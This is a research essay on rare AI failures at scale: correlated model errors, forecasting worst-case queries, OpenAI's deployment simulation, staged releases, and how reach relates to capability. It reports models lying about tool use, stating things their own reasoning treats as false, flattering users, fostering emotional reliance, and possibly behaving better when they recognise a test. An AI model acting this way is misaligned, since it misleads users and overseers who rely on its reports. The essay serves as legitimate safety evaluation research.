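| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Correlation between errors of leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one |

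Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Someone who checks a wrong answer with a second leading chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

Asking many models doesn't necessarily help either. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but users couldn't have known which one.

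Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all the models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). That is more than twice the 2.3% Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. However, the estimate rests on only those 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

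You can't work out how often a whole group of models fails together just from how often each pair does. Suppose three chatbots are each wrong on half of a set of questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none of them.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such studies show that models are unusually alike. Unrelated models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose two unrelated models get every easy question right and 40% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong on 20% of all questions, so you might expect both to be wrong on 4%, but they are both wrong on 8%. The objection deserves attention partly because Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture and Garg worked on the study of 350 models.

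When Jo and colleagues accounted for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was, much of the models' apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' mistakes, so a blind spot the models share can look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models didn't seem correlated; the correlation appeared once they added models from other companies.

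Two chatbots may give a user the same wrong answer because the question was hard or because the models are alike. The user is misled either way, but using more varied models helps only in the second case. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found some evidence that variety helps. They estimated how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well compression software could shorten two models' answers together. After allowing for chance, the most different pairs shared about half as many mistakes as the most similar pairs. Models from different companies were not necessarily independent.

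People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs that people wrote separately to the same specification failed together significantly more often than by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote using 23 AI models, and also found substantial overlap in their failures, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

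### Updates for everyone, and copies nobody can recall

When a company runs a model on its own computers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can replace the model for every user at once. A bad update can therefore make the product worse for everyone within a day or two, and a correction can repair it just as fast, as happened with the GPT-4o rollback. But a correction may also bring new faults to every user. When OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna less flattering, for example, the model began to make more factual errors.

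Other companies build products on these hosted models. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it and a third adds safety filters and company information. Each usually sees and controls only its own part. If the supplier changes the model, the company running the chatbot may see the chatbot's answers get worse without knowing why.

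Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can publish a better version later but can't make people install it or delete the old one. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

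A less popular model can do more harm if its faulty copies are replaced slowly. If a hosted chatbot fails 10,000 times a day and its maker fixes the fault after four days, it will have failed 40,000 times. An open-weight model with the same fault and a tenth of the reach would fail 1,000 times a day. If its maker also publishes a fix after four days, but only 1% of the remaining faulty copies are replaced each day, the model will fail about 104,000 times in total, mostly after the fix is published.

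Nobody knows the real replacement rate, because people can run open-weight models without telling the developer. Download counts are a poor guide. Bommasani and colleagues noted that people and programs downloaded BERT, an open-weight language model from Google, 24 million times in one month of 2022, but the same user may download a model many times.

Open weights also protect users from bad updates, since nobody can change a copy on someone else's computer. If developers adapt their copies in different ways, the copies may also fail in different ways. In Bommasani and colleagues' tests, models failed together more often when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. An attacker who finds a weakness in the original can still try it on every copy, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which attacks designed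 for one model also worked on others with a similar structure.

### Harm from good answers

Some harms appear only when many people get the same answer, even if the answer is right. If a travel assistant recommends the same quiet beach to 100,000 people, each recommendation is accurate when given, but the beach will be crowded if many of them go. Someone grading the answers one at a time would find no failures. Jo and colleagues cite a more serious possibility, that companies using similar pricing algorithms could keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

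The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that nearly all the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) ran a similar test on 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. Of 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with some responses offering several metaphors.

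Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but object that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried and that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompt. "River" may be what most people would say too. But Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers to creative tasks much more alike than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, but most users won't think to do that.

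People who consult the same few models when forming opinions may start to make the same mistakes. The average of many forecasts is usually better than a single forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. If the errors of any two forecasters correlate at 0.2, averaging 1,000 forecasts works about as well as averaging five independent ones. At 0.77, the correlation between the models Spiro tested, averaging 1,000 forecasts works about as well as averaging 1.3 independent ones.

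Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, by comparing predictions on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a likely range from 2.7% away from them to 7.3% towards them.

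This is weak evidence that models don't influence opinion. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and beat all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions. The second set of predictions dates from around February 2023, before the three models were released and when few people had used a chatbot for long. Spiro estimates that a study would need about 500 such questions to reliably detect an effect of the size observed.

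## Can rare failures be found before they reach millions?

The obvious way to find a chatbot's failures before release is to ask it many questions and grade the answers. But if a company asks 10,000 questions and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because a chatbot that failed that often would have a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, after *n* tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

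People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). The table shows how many failures a test could miss, even if it finds none, in a product that handles one billion messages a day.

| Tests without a failure | The failure rate could still be | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
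| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

Even these limits hold only if the test questions resemble what people will ask and the graders recognise failures. Safety tests often contain only hundreds or thousands of questions, and testers usually choose hard ones.

### Forecasting the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to get more information out of a small test. A chatbot that answers the same question many times gives different answers, and a few may be bad even if most are fine. The paper calls the share of bad answers the question's elicitation probability. If that probability is 0.1%, the chatbot would almost always pass a single test on the question, so a pass or fail result would usually miss the risk.

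A few questions that are unusually likely to get a bad answer often account for most of the risk. Suppose that 999,999 of a million questions each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a bad answer, and the last one has a 50% chance. If people ask each question once, the 999,999 produce 0.001 bad answers on average and the last one produces 0.5, or 500 times as many. A product that receives more questions is more likely to receive one of these high-risk questions. Researchers therefore try to predict the highest chance of a bad answer among 10,000 or 100,000 questions after testing only 1,000 or so.

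To do this they convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern, where *a* and *b* are constants:

**log(share of questions that score above *s*) ≈ *a* × *s* + *b***

On a graph this is a straight line. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to questions too rare for the test to include. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same proportion. In the invented example below, the exponent falls by a third each time, from 6 to 4 and then to about 2.7 and 1.8.

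| How rare the question is | Chance of a bad answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test of 1,000 questions |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 questions |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no bad answers, but the forecast includes a question that would get a bad answer about once in 60 tries.

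The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a few hundred and check the forecast against tens of thousands of others. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error across those sizes was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

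For a company with a mass product, the number of bad questions matters more than the worst one, because the company already knows that something will go wrong somewhere. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of questions whose elicitation probability would exceed a set level, such as 50%, when the test had found too few such questions to measure that share directly. With 1,000 test questions, these forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about six, compared with about 11,000 for the bell-curve method.

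For most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than collecting thousands of answers, but it misses every other way of saying the same thing. They also assumed that people would ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, whereas people who want to misuse a chatbot will change their approach when it refuses. Finally, they checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion messages a day spans six.

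### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The follow-up by Angell and colleagues estimates the chance of any harmful answer, so it doesn't depend on one chosen sentence. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without using tricks to get around the safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one.

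Asking every question 10,000 times is impractical, so the researchers made rare answers more common. They altered the model's internal calculations to produce an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Using this method, called importance sampling, they measured failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with only 500 answers. The same number of answers from the original model would usually include no failures.

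They also found that small changes in wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. They estimated that one question about spreading xenophobia would draw a harmful answer from Llama about once in eight million tries, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings would draw one 28% of the time. A company that tests only one wording of a dangerous question may therefore learn very little about how the model responds to other wordings.

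Angell and colleagues then used the results from 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so the second group mostly contained other versions of questions in the first. Real users would ask about subjects neither group covered. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering.

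Collecting more answers doesn't help if the grader counts the wrong thing as a failure. In the repeated-prompt tests described earlier, the forecasts for Gemma and GPT-OSS changed several-fold with the definition of failure. Broadwater also compared these results with a conventional benchmark that used three answers per prompt, where Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. Broadwater concludes that short tests hide differences between models.

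Repetition can't be the whole explanation, however, because asking a question 100 times instead of three makes the average more precise but doesn't push it up or down. Under the benchmark's scoring rules, Gemma's answers from the longer test score about 0.88. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two tests probably graded similar answers differently.

### Replaying real conversations

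OpenAI has tried to avoid unrealistic test questions by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as helping with self-harm or lying about having used a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will behave badly after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it to test the forecast.

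OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, for comparison.

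| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presents as true something its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

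The simulation correctly predicted that the new model would lie about tools three times as often as the old one. It also predicted that the model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its old level. The simulation underestimated the rate of the calculator trick by a factor of 21. At a billion messages a day, it would have predicted 17,000 failures a day when there would actually be 352,000.

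The last column also gives the rate of bad replies in real conversations, which OpenAI's earlier posts on mental health left out. If 5.2 replies in 100,000 reinforce delusions or mania, a billion messages a day would lead to about 52,000 such replies. That estimate is rough because the sample covered only Thinking models and users who let OpenAI train on their chats, and it excluded conversations with attached files. The rate is also based on roughly 36 replies, some of which may be false alarms.

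OpenAI registered its forecasts and hypotheses before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, and its main hypothesis failed. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, where its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. Over three releases, it also correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with changes that large. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13.

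Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behaved, and think engineers can fix them. They found that changes in what users asked about caused smaller errors, but this may not hold for a model with new abilities that people use in new ways.

Replaying real conversations also seems to give a model few clues that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. The researchers asked a copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests. It labelled almost every conventional test as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

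### How rare is too rare?

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure below that rate could still occur up to 5,000 times a day. Even a failure with a rate of exactly 1 in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies.

A company needs more examples to notice a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By their calculation, the audit could reliably detect only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, which is nearly 29,000 times a day at a billion messages a day. This assumes that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is a single case, the calculator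 trick, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release in November 2025 if OpenAI had been using the method then.

Flattery isn't one of the 20 behaviours, although two of them, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, are among its worst results. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered so many people that replaying a few thousand ordinary conversations would probably have exposed the problem, but only if someone had asked the grader to look for flattery. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve its forecasts, but it was forecasting how often individual replies are bad. A chatbot can draw someone into a delusion over weeks through replies that each look acceptable.

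### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

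The WildChat forecasts were rough but useful. OpenAI reports that they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent conversations. They also identified which of two models did better on a given kind of failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Outsiders usually can't see that reasoning, but hiding it made the forecasts only somewhat worse.

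The forecasts' errors were about 37 times larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks than for other failures. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that the researchers used had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An auditor who relied on WildChat would therefore see few of the long, intense conversations that seem to do the most damage. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, but they acknowledge that the OpenAI model that graded the replies may have favoured OpenAI's own models.

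Outsiders also need the company's help to check their forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll know how far off WildChat was only because they could compare it with OpenAI's private data. They call on other AI companies to make the same comparison.

### Watching a small release

Releasing a new model to a small share of users first can reveal failures that are too rare to find with any test of practical size. If a company's users send a billion messages a day and 1% of them get the new model, it will receive about ten million messages a day. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages will then happen about 50 times a day, and one that occurs once in ten million will happen about once. These failures still harm the first users, but the harm is about a hundredth of what a full release would cause. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which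 could warn a company that a bad answer is becoming likely before anyone receives one.

A company can also run an A/B test on these first users. The flattering GPT-4o passed OpenAI's A/B tests because they measured whether people liked it. A test could measure harm instead, but it would have to be very large. The table starts from OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. It shows how many users each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had raised this rate, and how many more people would show such signs each week if all 900 million users had the new model.

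| Rise in the weekly rate | Users needed in each group | Extra people per week after full release |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles, to 0.14% | 34,000 | 630,000 |
| By half, to 0.105% | 112,000 | 315,000 |
| By a tenth, to 0.077% | 2.4 million | 63,000 |
| By a hundredth, to 0.0707% | 225 million | 6,300 |

OpenAI has enough users to detect a 10% rise in the rate of a rare failure if it looks for one. To detect a 1% rise, it would have to give the new model to a quarter of its users, and by then much of the harm would already be happening. Most developers have far fewer users and could detect only the largest changes.

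Comparing one week with the next is also difficult, because a modest increase in bad replies could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of bad reply often varied more while one model was in use than it changed when a new model replaced it, though changes to the instructions ChatGPT receives may explain some of this.

Slow harm is even harder to find, because a two-week test can't detect damage that takes six months to appear, however many people take part. A company could keep a small random group on the old model for a year and compare it with everyone else, but if the old model had the same fault, the two groups would look alike. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 also flattered people, so a comparison with it would have measured only how much worse the update was. Usage data can also mislead, because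 a user who stops visiting may have lost interest or come to harm, and one who visits more often may be satisfied or dependent.

### Who reads the conversations?

AI graders can check millions of conversations, but someone has to decide what to do about the ones they flag. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, a billion messages a day would include 500,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts. If a person spent three minutes on each, the company would need about 3,125 reviewers working eight hours every day. With 3,000, it would fall behind by 20,000 messages a day. After a month, 600,000 messages would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than a day if reviewers took them in order. Reading the most urgent cases first would help if the software could identify them. A late review can still help the company correct the model, but it may come too late to help the person who wrote the message.

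OpenAI does have people read prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that hundreds of contractors summarise what each user wanted and rate several possible replies from one to seven. One of their aims is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. This review could catch common faults of tone, such as GPT-4o's flattery. But hundreds of people can read only a tiny fraction of a billion messages a day, so they would rarely see a failure that happens once in 200,000.

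Having contractors read conversations also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI removes names, addresses and similar details before contractors see a conversation, but it acknowledges that its filter can miss some identifying information. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. If people learn that strangers may read their chats, some may stop telling ChatGPT that they are in trouble. The number of flagged messages would then fall even if just as many people were in distress.

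## Does reach grow with capability?

Rare failures add up to a large total only in products that many people use, and people may use a product because it works well. Those who think that weak systems can do only limited damage could use this point to defend their view. If better models attract more users and are used for more important tasks, then reach depends on capability, and so does total harm, even when each failure is small.

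Greater capability could increase total harm in three ways. Better models may attract more people. The research that improves models may also make them cheaper to run, so that people use them more. And people may trust better models with tasks where mistakes do more harm.

But the reply also requires weak systems to stay small, and some haven't. Recommender systems gained billions of users by predicting clicks, and school districts across the United States adopted teacher scores that O'Neil compared to random numbers. Wide reach doesn't require capability, though capability could still explain much of the reach of chatbots, which people choose to use.

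### Do better models attract more people?

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Its models also became much more capable over that period. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of skill into one index, and it found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

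If capability were the main cause of ChatGPT's growth, steady progress should have brought fairly steady growth. It didn't.

| Period | Weekly users added | Index points gained, at 14 a year | Users added per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 550 million | 14 | 39 million |
| October 2025 to late July 2026 | About 200 million | 11 | 18 million |
| Late July to late September 2026 | About 200 million | 2.3 | 86 million |

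The last two rows rely on an OpenAI manager's remark, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, that ChatGPT had added about 200 million weekly users in two months. Something other than the pace of research must explain why growth slowed and then sharply increased. Competition from rivals probably explains part of the slow period. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and CTV News mentions increased competition.

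ChatGPT's early growth had little to do with capability. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI had been selling similar models to programmers for months, but few other people had noticed. The main change was a free website where anyone could type a question.

Revenue follows capability more closely. By one estimate, the leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index, or roughly every year of progress. But spending on data centres and sales staff rose over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show that capability caused the growth. Revenue also comes mostly from a minority of users. OpenAI had just over 100 million paying customers in December 2026, about one for every 12 weekly ChatGPT users.

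*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers business use of AI models, mainly through data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models from many companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. Total use on OpenRouter rose quickly throughout 2025, but most major releases caused no unusual jump. A better model that takes over its predecessor's users changes how often those users meet a failure, but doesn't add to reach.

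The most capable model wasn't always the most used, either. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% on a coding test, against 72.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost more than twice as much. Developers still used Claude more, though Google was limiting use of its new model at the time, and coding tests may miss qualities that programmers value. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but far from the best, seemed to bring in the most new use.

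These studies cover the weeks around each release, so they would miss a slower effect. Developers may build more products because they expect models to keep improving. Capability would then drive the whole upward trend, but no single release would stand out.

Agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, are the clearest case of capability creating use, because weaker models couldn't do the work. OpenAI said in early 2026 that Codex, its coding agent, had more than two million weekly users after growing fivefold, and that the company's API for software developers was processing 15 billion tokens a minute. The API processed 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and six billion in October 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. API use therefore grew 75-fold while ChatGPT's weekly users grew ninefold.

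Capability seems to affect how much work people hand over to AI more than how many people use it. Codex had about one user for every 450 ChatGPT users. Agents could still do a lot of damage with so few users, since one agent's mistake can affect a whole company.

### Users who never chose the model

Companies with popular products can give a model enormous reach by adding it to them, as Google did with AI Overviews, which run on a lightweight model, and Apple did with its notification summaries. In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, had a billion monthly users. Meta's Llama 4 models, released a month earlier, had disappointed many developers. ChatGPT, with stronger models, had around 500 million weekly users that spring, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a monthly count includes people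 who tried the assistant once and never returned.

Quality and distribution are harder to separate for Google's Gemini app, which gained 350 million users in a year and passed a billion (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's models improved a lot in that year, but Google also puts Gemini on Android phones. Quality may matter even when people don't choose the product. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said AI features were driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years. He has an interest in saying so, and query counts also rise when people rephrase a question after a bad answer.

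Some people stay with a model for reasons that have little to do with its capability. Many preferred GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5, and the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in A/B tests because users returned to it more often. Flattery is a failure, so in that case the failure itself increased use. A product can therefore gain reach because it fails often, and total harm then rises with both the failure rate and the amount of use.

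Better models attract more people, but mainly once a product is good enough to be useful. After that, price, habit, tone and a place on the home screen seem to matter about as much as model quality. We can't measure exactly how much each factor contributes, because no company has randomly given some countries a better model and others a better-known app.

### Do lower prices raise use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Many people expect AI use to grow in the same way. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief in which the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew to 5.5 times its earlier level.

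Price probably explains less than half of that growth. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold the same model at different prices, which holds quality constant. When one company's price fell by 1%, its sales rose by about 1.1%. At that rate, halving the price would multiply use by about 2.2, so other causes would have to explain a further factor of 2.5. Bain's analysts point to customers who upgrade to newer models and to agents that use more tokens per request.

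Even 2.2 is probably too high for the short run, because some of the extra sales came from customers who left another seller of the same model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that total demand responds little to price, although many hobbyists and developers moved to cheap models. The effect could be bigger over several years, a possibility Demirer and colleagues leave open, because firms need time to build products around a cheaper model.

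Budgets can also limit how much businesses use AI. Rogelberg reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. By September, the price that American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, but the 1% of firms that spent most on AI still cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

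Lower prices increase use, though how much is uncertain. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because lower prices extend the reach of weak models as well as strong ones, and often extend it more for the weak ones. The share of business use that went to the most capable models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month, as companies steered staff towards cheaper models by default. In this case, efficiency increases reach while the typical model people use becomes less capable than it could be.

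### Do people trust better models with more?

OpenAI wrote when it announced a billion users that "as people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, said that people first used ChatGPT mostly for writing and coding and have since moved into questions about money and health, for which it now searches the web. Better answers and web search could plausibly explain the change, but so could three years of habit, and OpenAI hasn't published data that would separate these explanations.

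The business data partly fit the idea. *State of AI* found that firms with critical tasks pay high prices for models they trust. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models averaging 0.51 on an intelligence index, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32. The index started at 0, and the best model in late 2025 scored a little over 0.7.

But willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. In the same data, people working on search engine optimisation, which moves web pages up Google's results, paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input, while people doing legal work paid 16 cents. Someone can lose a home or a job because of a legal mistake, but customers pay for what a better answer is worth to them, and a bad answer may harm someone else. The figures cover one month on one marketplace, and much of the legal work may consist of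 sorting long documents, which a cheap model can do.

People also trust weak systems with serious matters. Clinics adopted transcription tools built on Whisper, which sometimes invented sentences, and users told GPT-4o about their suicidal thoughts because it was available and kind to them. Trust depends on how a system sounds as well as on how good it is. People probably do give more capable systems more consequential work, most clearly in programming, but weaker systems can also fail severely.

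### The strongest models start small

Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's strongest model in October 2026, topped one AI index, according to Rijo. Kanchwala reports that Google gave it first to selected cybersecurity experts. A model that can find weaknesses in software could do great damage in the wrong hands, so a company has good reason to limit the reach of such a capable model. Most ChatGPT users, meanwhile, don't pay, so they get GPT-6 Luna.

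Even without such limits, most use goes to middling models. In December 2025, models that scored about 0.6 or less on the index handled nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter, while the best scored above 0.7. But the score of the model handling the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

New abilities therefore seem to reach wide use some time after they appear in the best models. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and a company that can't afford to offer an ability free today may be able to by 2028. If so, capability does determine reach in the long run, but by the time an ability reaches a billion people, the models providing it are no longer the most capable. A restricted release gives the company time to fix some faults before then. But a release to cybersecurity experts, for example, is unlikely to reveal faults that appear only among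 ordinary users, such as flattery of lonely people.

### Falling failure rates against rising use

A more capable model often fails less, which works against its wider use. The total number of failures stays the same when use grows by exactly as much as the failure rate shrinks:

**growth in use that cancels an improvement = old failure rate ÷ new failure rate**

In the test of Google's AI Overviews, the error rate fell from 15% to 9%. The total number of errors returns to its earlier level once use grows 1.67 times. How soon that happens depends on how use is measured.

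| Measure of use | Growth | Time until it cancels a cut from 15% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 1.5 times from October 2025 to September 2026 | About 15 months |
| Google's API traffic, in tokens (Rijo) | 1.4 times in three months | About 4.5 months |
| Tokens consumed, by Bain's estimate (Rogelberg) | 5.5 times in a year | About 3.6 months |

Token use grows faster than the number of users or answers, because an agent may use thousands of tokens on one task. The last two rows therefore overstate how quickly new mistakes reach people. The first row may understate that speed if each person also asks more questions than before.

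Nobody has published a running total of failures for any large product, but a few can be estimated.

| Product and failure | Change in failure rate | Growth in use needed to cancel it | Likely change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, wrong answers, October 2025 to February 2026 | Down 40% | 1.67 times | Down |
| ChatGPT, bad replies about severe mental health symptoms, August 2025 to September 2026 | Down 65% | 2.9 times | Down by about 40%, if the rate held |
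| ChatGPT, encouraging emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Up 2.5 times | None | Up at least 2.5 times |

Searches with Overviews are unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in four months, so Google's total number of errors probably fell over that period. It may well have risen over a longer one, because the share of searches with an Overview seems to have more than doubled between March 2025 and July 2026. If the estimates for those two months are comparable, the error rate would have had to fall by about 60% to keep the total level. It is doubtful that they are comparable, because they come from different samples of searches, and nobody measured the error rate in March 2025.

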